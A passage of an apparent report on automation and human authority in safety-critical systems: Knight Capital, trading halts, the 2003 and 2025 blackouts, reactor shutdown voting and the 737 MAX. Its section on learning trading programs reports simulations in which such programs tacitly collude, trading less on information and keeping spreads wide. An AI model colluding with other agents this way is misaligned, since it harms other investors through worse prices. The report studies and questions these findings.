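As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The firm had recorded this limit but did not enforce it automatically. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held several kinds of trade, so staff could not quickly tell where the position had come from.

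Knight's staff suspected the new code and then removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which let Power Peg run on those as well. The firm had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff could have disconnected the router without first understanding the fault, though this would have interrupted some customers' orders.

Knight's employees were on the loop throughout, with the authority to stop the router and 45 minutes in which to do it. They did not stop it in time because they tried to diagnose the problem while the firm was losing about $10 million a minute. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, much as NORAD's test data had reached its live screens, and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system without checking whether its other systems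 had similar weaknesses.

### Limits before an order leaves the firm

Knight was already subject to a rule that should have prevented this. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and it began to apply in July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block several kinds of order before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
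- orders whose price or size looks like a mistake;
- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied, but they had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

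The rule is good because the check happens before the trade and does not require anyone to be watching. Its weakness is that each firm builds its own controls, and a regulator may discover a gap only after an accident. The rule also would not have prevented the flash crash. Waddell & Reed meant to sell 75,000 contracts and could afford to, so a check on capital or duplicate orders would not have blocked the sale.

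### Trading halts

Halts deal with that second problem because they respond to the price, not to any one firm's orders. Market-wide halts existed in 2010, but they required a fall of at least 10 percent in the Dow, and a 10 percent fall after 2:30 p.m. would not have triggered one. Within weeks, regulators and exchanges began a trial that halted trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes. About 30 such stocks had fallen that far on 6 May, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’*. Broader rules replaced the trial from 2013.

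| Halt | What triggers it | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market-wide, first and second levels | The S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent below the previous day's close, before 3:25 p.m. | Share trading stops across the country for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, third level | The S&P 500 falls 20 percent | Share trading stops for the day |
| Single stock | The price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average, usually 5 percent either way for large companies and 10 percent for most others | Trading in that stock stops for at least five minutes |
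| Chicago futures pause | The price moves by a set amount within a set time | Matching stops briefly, but traders can still enter orders |

The futures pause applies to sharp rises as well as falls. On 13 December 2022, surprisingly low American inflation figures sent share futures sharply upwards, and the exchange's computer briefly suspended trading in the E-mini for the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* includes a chart that shows a gap in prices for that minute.

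The market-wide halt had its main test in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered the first-level halt on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the market never fell far enough to trigger the second level. On three of the four days, the market still closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. This does not mean the halts failed, because a pause can bring back buyers who have left because prices look wrong, as in 2010, but it cannot change the bad news that is pushing prices down.

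Halts can also make selling worse. An investor who expects the market to close may sell now to avoid being trapped, which brings the closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5 percent fall and closure for the day after 7 percent. The market crossed both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when it reached the second within minutes of reopening. The authorities then suspended the scheme. The thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with gaps of 6 and 7 points in the American system. This narrow gap was probably a large part of the problem, because anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had very little time.

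Halting one security while related ones keep trading can also disrupt the related ones. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted single stocks and funds nearly 1,300 times. Many of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Arbitrageurs normally buy a fund when it becomes cheaper than the shares inside it, but they could not do so safely when halts left some of those shares without a current price. Without those buyers, some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

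### Programs that learn to trade

Waddell & Reed's program followed a rule that a person could read, but trading programs that learn from experience may develop behaviour that nobody wrote down. Much of the recent research is about whether these programs learn to collude, keeping prices favourable to themselves instead of competing.

For example, suppose two firms quote prices for a share, and each earns $3 a round while both keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. One firm could narrow its gap, take most of the customers and earn $5 for one round. If the other then narrows its own gap for the next five rounds, and each firm earns only $1 in each of them, the first firm gains $2 and then loses $10. A program that tries narrowing its gap often enough may learn to leave it wide. In 2020 Calvano and co-workers showed that simple learning programs that set prices for goods could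 reach such an outcome without communicating.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews later work on financial markets, including simulations by Dou and co-workers (2025) in which programs acted as speculators with private information about a share's true value. Competing speculators would trade heavily on this information and quickly push the price to the right level. The programs learned to trade less on it, which kept the price wrong for longer and increased all their profits. Other investors faced less accurate prices and found it harder to trade.

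Dou and co-workers found two ways in which this happens. The first is the threat of punishment, which works only when prices are not too efficient and the speculators' advantage in information is not too large. They call the second "artificial stupidity". A program that trades aggressively at an unlucky moment may give that strategy a low score and seldom use it again. If all the programs learn in the same flawed way, they all trade cautiously and profit together, even though none monitors the others. This second mechanism persisted even in efficient markets.

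Market makers may similarly learn to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices wider than competition would produce. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes a simulation by Cont and Xiong (2024) in which competing market makers settled on these wider gaps.

Programs that can learn to collude are a practical threat only if they learn quickly enough. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms selling goods and found that more advanced learning programs could begin to collude within 50,000 rounds. That would take 137 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day, but just over two days of the American market's normal hours for a trading program that changes its quote every second. In 36 percent of Frick's simulations, the programs had learned punishments that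 made it unprofitable to undercut the other for a single round.

There are good reasons to doubt that real markets work like this. Frick's simulation had two identical firms and customers who responded predictably, while more than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini over four days in May 2010. An earlier review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), noted that some of the first results disappeared once researchers added random noise, and that collusion might be harder to sustain among better learning programs because they experiment more. But far fewer than 15,000 traders may matter, since about 15 accounts made up a third of the volume. No regulator appears to have shown that learning programs have colluded in a live stock market, and proving it would be hard because there would be no messages or meetings to find.

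Regulators know more about how common AI is in finance than about what it does in trading. In a survey published in November 2024, the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that 75 percent of responding firms were using AI, but that only 2 percent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The 2 percent figure covers banks and insurers as well as traders. It counts uses of AI rather than orders or money, so a program that trades all day counts the same as one that sorts letters. It also leaves out trading programs with fixed rules, which made millions of trades without a person approving each one long before anyone called such programs AI.

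A more familiar danger is that many programs make the same mistake at once. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly plunged. If many firms used the same model, one misread message could make them all sell at once. Errors with a shared cause are the problem here, as they are with missile-warning sensors. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, markets can cope with many foolish traders if their errors are independent, but not necessarily if the traders share a model.

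A trading halt could interrupt that kind of selling, because a large enough price move triggers it regardless of the cause. It would not stop programs that had learned to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices slightly too wide. Investors would pay a little more on every trade, but prices would never move far enough to trigger a halt.

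## Electricity grids: the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

An electricity grid's lines store almost no energy, so power stations and batteries have to supply electricity at the moment customers use it. The grid therefore cannot pause the way a stock exchange can when it halts trading for five seconds or a whole day.

The grid's frequency shows whether supply and demand match. Most large power stations use steam or falling water to turn heavy generators, which all spin in step with the alternating current. The current alternates 50 times a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 times in North America. If a power station fails, customers keep using as much electricity as before. The missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

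### How fast the frequency falls

Let $S$ be the total capacity of the running generators and $f_0$ the normal frequency. The inertia constant $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that capacity. The stored energy at normal speed is therefore $HS$. It varies with the square of the speed, so at frequency $f$ it is

$$E = HS\left(\frac{f}{f_0}\right)^2.$$

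If supply falls short of demand by $\Delta P$, the machines lose energy at that rate. Near the normal frequency, this gives

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{\Delta P \, f_0}{2HS}.$$

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 3 seconds is running generators with a total capacity of 30 gigavolt-amperes (roughly equivalent to gigawatts, or GW) and suddenly loses 2 GW of generation. The frequency falls by $2 \times 50 / (2 \times 3 \times 30)$, or about 0.56 Hz a second. At that rate it would reach 49 Hz in about 1.8 seconds. In practice, other generators would start to slow the fall within that time, but an operator would barely have had time to notice the alarm.

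So engineers have given the fastest jobs to machines and left people the slower ones:

| Layer | Time scale | What it does | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protective relays | Fractions of a second | Disconnect a line, transformer or generator when a reading crosses a limit | Engineers, when they set the limit |
| Generator response | Seconds | Lets more steam or water into the turbines as the frequency falls | Engineers, when they set the controls |
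| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds | Sends new output targets from a central computer to selected power stations | Engineers beforehand, though operators can switch it off |
| Markets and operators | Minutes to hours | Choose which power stations run and which lines are in service | People, with software to help them |

If the first three layers cannot stop the fall in frequency, relays start to disconnect customers, which is called load shedding. In continental Europe, this begins at about 49 Hz. Like a trading halt, load shedding responds to a measurement, whatever the cause. It worked in Great Britain on 9 August 2019, when the frequency fell to about 48.8 Hz after two large power stations failed. More than a million customers lost power for nearly an hour, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's article *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), but the rest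 of the grid kept running.

A protective relay has full control of its own circuit breaker and acts too quickly for anyone to veto it. It needs that control because excessive current can burn out a transformer and excessive voltage can destroy insulation. A large transformer may take more than a year to replace, so disconnecting one also protects equipment needed to restart the grid. But disconnecting a line can spread an outage, because the power it was carrying moves at once to other lines and may overload them too.

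### 14 August 2003: a silent alarm

The 2003 blackout began in Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how the grid slowly weakened that afternoon while its operators thought it was operating normally.

FirstEnergy's operators relied on software to sound an alarm when a line disconnected or a reading went out of range. At 2:14 p.m. that software stalled without any sign that it had. The server it ran on failed at 2:41, and the backup failed at 2:54. Computer staff restarted the system at 3:08 but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working. The software's manufacturer later traced the fault to a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to change the same data at the same moment.

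FirstEnergy then lost three major transmission lines:

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of its limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3:05 p.m. | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 3:32 p.m. | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star–South Canton | 93% |

As the lines warmed up, they sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, although none of the lines was overloaded. Relays correctly disconnected each line, which pushed more power onto those that remained.

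A second control room, run by MISO, the organisation that coordinated the region's utilities, should have noticed. But its program for estimating the state of the whole grid from measurements had stopped producing usable results shortly after noon because it lacked the status of one line. An analyst switched off the program's automatic runs to fix the problem and forgot to switch them back on. After further trouble, the program returned to full automatic operation only at 4:04 p.m.

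Meanwhile, other utilities telephoned FirstEnergy to report problems on its lines. Its operators discounted the calls because they had received no alarms. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because they trusted the absence of alarms over other evidence. They realised at about 3:42 that their computers were at fault, 88 minutes after the alarms had failed.

The operators still had 24 minutes. The investigators concluded that by about 3:46 the only remedy left was to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron, but nobody did. Cutting power to part of two cities is a hard decision for someone who has only just learned of a problem, but an operator who had known since 3:05 could have tried milder measures first.

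At 4:05:57 a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star. The line had no short circuit, but the current was so high and the voltage so low that the relay's readings matched those of a distant short circuit. Relays then automatically disconnected lines and generators across the north-east, and within about seven minutes more than 500 generating units had shut down. The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

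### 28 April 2025: a rise in voltage

The blackout in Spain and Portugal was a failure to control voltage. Operators control voltage mainly with reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Lines that carry little power produce reactive power, which tends to raise the voltage.

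A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the main findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* goes through the 472-page report in more detail.

In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid twice began to swing between regions. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. Both measures reduced the load on Spanish lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within limits at 12:32 p.m., when it began to climb quickly.

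| Time | Event | Generation lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
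| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects, and the grid collapses | |

Smaller generators, some on rooftops, also disconnected or cut their output. The total loss before the two countries' grids lost synchronism was more than 2,500 MW.

The grid should have been able to survive that loss. The operators of the continental grid plan for the sudden loss of 3 GW, and the frequency of a grid that large falls very little when a few power stations fail. In a grid with ten times the generators of the earlier example, losing 2 GW would lower the frequency by only about 0.06 Hz in the first second.

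But each plant that disconnected had also been absorbing reactive power, so losing it raised the voltage further and triggered the relays at other plants. The loop resembles the one between volume and selling in the flash crash. It started while the transmission voltage was still within the normal European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts. When the first transformer disconnected, the transmission line on one side of it was at 417.9 kilovolts, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The voltage on the other side of a transformer can still be too high in that situation, and many plants also had relays set to disconnect sooner than the rules allowed.

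Load shedding began as designed once the frequency fell, but it was the wrong response to high voltage. It does not help a grid absorb reactive power, and disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further. Heavier spinning machines would not have prevented the blackout either. UKERC quotes the panel's finding that even with "significantly higher inertia values" Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism.

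Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, might have helped, but Spain's operators switched them on and off by hand. The operators had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the swings briefly made the voltage too low. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The loss of step came 79 seconds after the rise began and only 22 seconds after the first transformer disconnected, too soon for the operator imagined at the start of this report, who needed 110 seconds.

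All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the 2025 blackout. Digital Substation's figures for the two countries add up to about 31,500 MW of lost demand. Parts of Spain had no power for 16 hours.

### The dispute over responsibility

The panel declined to allocate liability, but everyone with something to lose has argued about it.

Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish grid, blamed power plants. In its June report, it traced the swings to a possible fault inside one plant and the lost generation to "defective trips", in which relays disconnected plants that should have stayed connected. It also found that some of the conventional power stations it had engaged to control the voltage had not done so properly.

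The power companies point to Red Eléctrica's planning. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the largest, paid for the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. EPRI found that the number of power stations scheduled to control the voltage that day was the lowest of 2025. One had dropped out the night before and nobody had replaced it. The operators also carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, which EPRI thinks can make it harder to keep track of the grid. EPRI disclaims any opinion on fault, but its sponsors supplied much of the data, and a study paid for by Red Eléctrica would probably have emphasized other things.

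The panel's findings partly support both sides. Many relays diverged from the requirements, and several large generators failed to provide the expected reactive power for the required 75 percent of the time. Red Eléctrica depended on manual switching. The two complaints are compatible, because each power station's performance mattered more when few were on duty.

The owners of wind and solar plants have a defence, because Spanish rules required them to keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power just as the grid needed them to absorb more. The plants could have responded to the voltage instead, but nobody required it. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had noticed this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says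 ENTSO-E report* (2026) quotes Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, as saying that the problem was voltage control, not renewables.

In April 2026 Spain's regulator, the CNMC, opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a "very serious" infringement in planning the day's generation, and 19 "serious" cases over power plants belonging to Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy and others, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica* (2026). The CNMC stressed that the cases do not assign the cause of the blackout to anyone. By December it had drafted its first proposed penalties, for minor infringements with a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last, Qué! reported in October.

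The CNMC has a stake in how blame is assigned, because it had confirmed that the Spanish grid could occasionally run at up to 435 kilovolts, even though some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage. This left no margin between a permitted voltage and a mass disconnection. Politicians also disagree about who is to blame. In the Senate's inquiry, the opposition People's Party held the energy minister and the head of Red Eléctrica's parent company directly responsible, while the governing Socialists described a systemic event with many causes, according to Libertad Digital's *Lluvia de expedientes de la CNMC por el apagón* (2026).

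### Losing sight and losing time

In Ohio, operators had an hour between the loss of the first major FirstEnergy line and the start of the cascade, but for most of it they did not know anything was wrong. Better alarms, or more attention to phone calls, could have prevented the blackout. In Spain, the operators could see the voltage rising but had little more than a minute to respond. Automatic disconnections were decisive there, and they happened at plants the control room did not run, under settings it had not always checked.

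The two blackouts were more alike at the end, since the last seven minutes in 2003 were as automatic as any part of the 2025 event in Spain. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) still distinguishes the two by mechanism: most large blackouts spread as one line after another disconnects, while the one in Spain and Portugal came from an overlooked interaction between power swings and voltage.

Incentives partly explain settings like those at the Spanish plants. Suppose a voltage spike could do €10 million of damage to a plant, and disconnecting needlessly would cost the owner €10,000 in lost sales. By the rule used earlier for sprinklers, the owner should disconnect whenever the chance of damage is above about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that each needless disconnection also adds €5 million to the expected cost of a blackout for everyone else. Including that cost raises the threshold to about 33 percent.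 These figures are invented, but they show why grid rules have to specify when plants must stay connected, since owners who consider only their own losses will disconnect too soon.

### Machine learning in grid operation

Grid operators have used machine learning mostly to forecast and advise. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the operator of most of the Texas grid, discusses more accurate forecasts and decision support that would give operators recommendations in real time but leave the choice to them. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, was cautious about its own trials. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the technology's potential as enormous but says it will take time to realize.

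Speed is a good reason to rely more on computers. EPRI notes that the programs that usually warn operators what would happen if another line failed run every 5 or 10 minutes, so operators who switch equipment rapidly can be working from outdated results. A model trained on many simulated failures could give an approximate answer almost immediately. But ENTSO-E's panel called the 2025 blackout the first of its kind in Europe, so a model trained only on past European failures would have had no example of it.

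Learned software gets closer to acting in two places, one of which is the relay. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a report by the IEEE PSRC, an engineering committee, lists among emerging applications neural networks that detect high-impedance faults, such as a broken line lying on dry ground. These faults can start fires while drawing too little current for an ordinary relay to detect. A learned relay would lose much of its value if it had to wait for approval, so this use would let machine learning make decisions on its own, though only about one line at a time.

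The other is the battery. Tesla sells software called Autobidder that forecasts prices and decides when a large battery should charge or discharge, within limits its owner sets. There is no public evidence that any national grid operator lets a learned program run the whole network. RTE, the French operator, has held competitions in which programs run whole simulated grids.

### What reliability standards demand

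North America's standards in 2003 were largely voluntary. NERC, the industry body that wrote them, found that FirstEnergy and MISO had broken several, but it had no power to fine them. Its own technical account is NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). Congress changed the law in 2005, and the standards became mandatory in 2007, with fines. Several of today's requirements read like a list of what went wrong in Ohio:

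- Utilities must keep trees clear of major lines.
- Control-room operators must hold a certificate.
- Operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes.
- A separate monitor must tell operators if their alarm software fails.
- Generators must not set their relays to disconnect them within a specified range of voltage and frequency.

The companies bear these duties whatever software they use. A utility may take advice from a machine-learning program, but the program's failure does not excuse a missed assessment.

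Assessing the grid every 30 minutes would have revealed the 2003 trouble in Ohio in time, but it would not have helped in 2025, when the grid collapsed in 79 seconds. Europe's rules also leave more to each country. According to EPRI, Europe has no collective requirement for standard certification or simulator training, and the panel's recommendations after the 2025 blackout are voluntary.

The panel recommends more automation. It wants grid operators to let the coils known as shunt reactors switch on automatically, generators to respond to the voltage wherever possible, and emergency plans to react to fast voltage changes as well as to frequency. None of this requires machine learning. For the coils, a controller that connects them when the voltage passes a fixed limit would be enough, provided that engineers set the limits for connecting and disconnecting far enough apart. If the limits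 are too close, a coil may switch on and off repeatedly and make the voltage swing.

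## Reactor shutdown systems and the Boeing 737 MAX

Nuclear power plants already have the kind of fast automatic response that the European panel wants for grid voltage. A reactor protection system shuts down the reactor when measurements cross a fixed limit, without waiting for an operator's approval. The flight software on Boeing's 737 MAX also acted without approval, but on much weaker evidence, and led to two crashes.

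### How a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor's heat comes from a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, releasing more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting all the rods stops the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers call this a trip or a scram.

The protection system measures the number of neutrons, the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, the water level, and the pressure inside the building that encloses the reactor, among other things. Engineers set a limit for each when they design the plant. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* traces how the signal travels in a common American design:

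1. A reading crosses its limit, and an electronic switch changes state.
2. Logic circuits check how many of the switches for that measurement have changed.
3. If enough have, the circuits cut the voltage that keeps a set of circuit breakers closed.
4. The breakers open, the magnets that hold up the control rods lose power, and the rods fall into the reactor.

A power failure also releases the rods, so the reactor shuts down if the system loses its electricity. (Some other designs push the rods in from below.)

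Operators can trip the reactor by hand at any time, but they can't veto an automatic trip. American design standards require a protective action to run to completion once it has begun.

### Two votes out of four

Many plants have four separate channels for each important measurement and shut down the reactor if any two readings cross the limit. Reactor staff learn this method, called two-out-of-four voting, from manuals such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Protection System* (2008).

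Suppose each channel has a probability $q$ of failing to respond to a real danger, and the same probability of responding when there is none. If the channels fail independently, the system misses a danger only when at least three of the four fail:

$$P(\text{missed}) = 4q^3(1-q) + q^4.$$

It trips needlessly when at least two channels give a false signal:

$$P(\text{false}) = 6q^2(1-q)^2 + 4q^3(1-q) + q^4.$$

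The table compares several voting rules, using an invented value of 1 percent for $q$. The fourth row shows a scheme described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*. This scheme divides the four sensors into two pairs and requires a signal from at least one sensor in each pair.

| Rule for a shutdown | Needless shutdown | Missed shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
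| One channel only | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of four | 3.9% | 0.000001% |
| Any two of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| One from each pair | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| All four | 0.000001% | 3.9% |

Two-out-of-four voting makes both needless and missed shutdowns much rarer than a single channel does. The remaining errors are mostly needless shutdowns, which are safer and about 150 times as likely as missed ones.

Voting also lets technicians test one channel while the reactor runs. If they take it out of the vote, two of the remaining three must vote for shutdown, and the chance of a missed shutdown rises to about 0.03 percent. If they count it as a vote for shutdown, any one of the other three can shut down the reactor, and the chance of a needless shutdown rises to about 3 percent.

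As with missile-warning sensors, this depends on the channels failing independently. If 1 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four, the chance of a missed shutdown is about 0.01 percent, 26 times as high as before. Designers therefore keep the channels electrically isolated and physically apart, according to an NRC manual. Some newer plants also have a second system built with different technology. *Development, Application and Licensing of FPGA Based Safety Systems*, by Tuite and Carvajal, describes the electronics for one at the Sanmen and Haiyang plants in China.

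Voting cannot protect against a fault in the equipment that carries out the result. On 25 February 1983 the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey signalled for a shutdown, but both circuit breakers stuck. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The breakers had also stuck three days earlier, but an operator had used the manual control at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed.

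### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Just after a shutdown stops the chain reaction, radioactive material in the fuel still produces heat equal to about 6 percent of full power, so the plant has to keep cooling the fuel. The most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant happened even though the reactor had shut down as designed.

At about four in the morning, pumps that helped cool the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. The pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and within seconds the protection system dropped the control rods. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room indicated that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

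About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which supplied around 1,000 gallons of water a minute, according to the Online Ethics Center. The operators had no instrument that measured the water level in the reactor. According to the NRC, they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the pressure, and assumed that the fuel was under water as long as that level was high. The open valve at the top of the tank kept that level high even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, so within minutes they cut back the emergency water.

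About 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. The emergency pumps had been supplying three times that rate, so the fuel would probably have stayed covered if the operators had left them running as they were. Instead, part of the reactor core melted. The small releases of radioactivity had no detectable health effects, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

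The operators were wrong to override the automatic system on emergency water, but they drew sensible conclusions from misleading instruments while more than 100 alarms went off. A supervisor from the next shift found the leak by working out that the relief valve was open, and had the operators close a backup valve, which no automatic system was designed to do.

The case is therefore good evidence against letting operators switch off cooling because of one indirect measurement, but weaker evidence for removing them from the control room. The NRC later required plants to show the actual position of relief valves and to install instruments to detect inadequate reactor cooling. Under the new procedures, operators could reduce the emergency water only after specified measurements showed that the fuel was safely covered and cool.

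### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on older 737s and sat in a different position on the wings, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate, according to The Washington Post's *FAA gives preliminary approval on design fixes for 737 Max* (2020). If a plane's nose points too high relative to the oncoming air, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. MCAS responded to a high nose angle by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

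The plane had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor's reading was falsely high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained in its proposed rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). The same false reading could set off a stall warning and an airspeed alert. Pilots could raise the nose with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released them.

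Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. A different crew had used them on the same aircraft the night before, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and had landed safely. But the pilots of Flight 610 would have had to diagnose a fault in a system they had never heard of while several other warnings distracted them. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

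After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 therefore knew more when the same thing happened on 10 March 2019, and they cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. But the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They apparently switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. American and French investigators later criticised the crew for leaving the engines at take-off power. That probably made the wheel harder to turn, but it doesn't excuse a design in which one bad sensor set off the emergency.

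The FAA allowed the plane to fly again in November 2020, after it required these changes:

| Problem | Change |
| --- | --- |
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much |
| MCAS could act again and again | It can act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots' switches do not reset it |
| Repeated movements could overpower the pilots | The pilots can always counter MCAS by pulling back on the column |
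| Pilots might not know that a sensor was wrong | A cockpit alert shows that the two sensors disagree |
| Pilots did not know about MCAS or how to respond | Revised emergency procedures and simulator training |
| A wiring fault could move the stabiliser | New routes for the wires |

The FAA's notice about the proposal lists the main design changes (FAA, 2020), and Aviation Today (2020) quotes the limit of one activation. The final rule also required a sensor test and a readiness flight for each aircraft (FAA, 2020).

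A second sensor can reveal that one of the two is wrong, but not which one, so the only cautious response to a disagreement is for MCAS to stay off. With a third, the computers could discard a reading that doesn't match the other two. Airbus planes have three, but this method fails if two sensors are wrong in the same way. That happened on a Lufthansa flight from Bilbao in November 2014, when two sensors froze. Their readings matched, so the computers ignored the third sensor, which was right, and pushed the nose down. The plane fell about 4,000 feet before the pilots recovered it.

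The limits on what MCAS can do are therefore at least as valuable as the second sensor, because they protect the plane even if both sensors are wrong, and the pilots can pull back on the column without diagnosing anything first. The old switches also let the pilots override MCAS, but only if they worked out what was happening and acted early enough.

### When the machine should have the last word

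The sprinkler rule from the start of this report sets the threshold for acting by comparing the costs of the two possible errors. It helps explain why the same amount of authority suits a reactor shutdown system but not the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Suppose a needless reactor shutdown costs $2 million and a missed one costs $20 billion. The system should then shut the reactor down if the chance of danger is above 0.01 percent, so occasional false alarms are acceptable.

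A needless push towards the ground can destroy the plane, while pilots can usually correct the nose themselves when it really is too high. If the expected harm from a needless push is four times that from failing to act, the software should push the nose down only when it is at least 80 percent likely that the nose is too high. A high reading from one sensor isn't enough for that much confidence, because airliners rarely come close to stalling and the reading may well come from a broken sensor.

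The machine should make the final decision when harm would come before a person could respond and the machine's action leads to a state that is safe for a while. A reactor that has just shut down still needs cooling, but the operators have time to find out what went wrong. An aircraft in flight has no such state. A person should make the final decision when the machine's action can cause a disaster, provided that she has enough time and some independent evidence, such as a view of the horizon.

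Reactors also let either people or machines start a shutdown, and neither can easily cancel one that the other has started. This works because shutting down is nearly always the safer choice. An aircraft has no such default, because whether it is safer to pitch the nose up or down depends on the situation.

There are exceptions even in aircraft. American F-16 fighters have software that pulls the plane up if it is about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out. The software waits until almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it.

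### AI in nuclear plants

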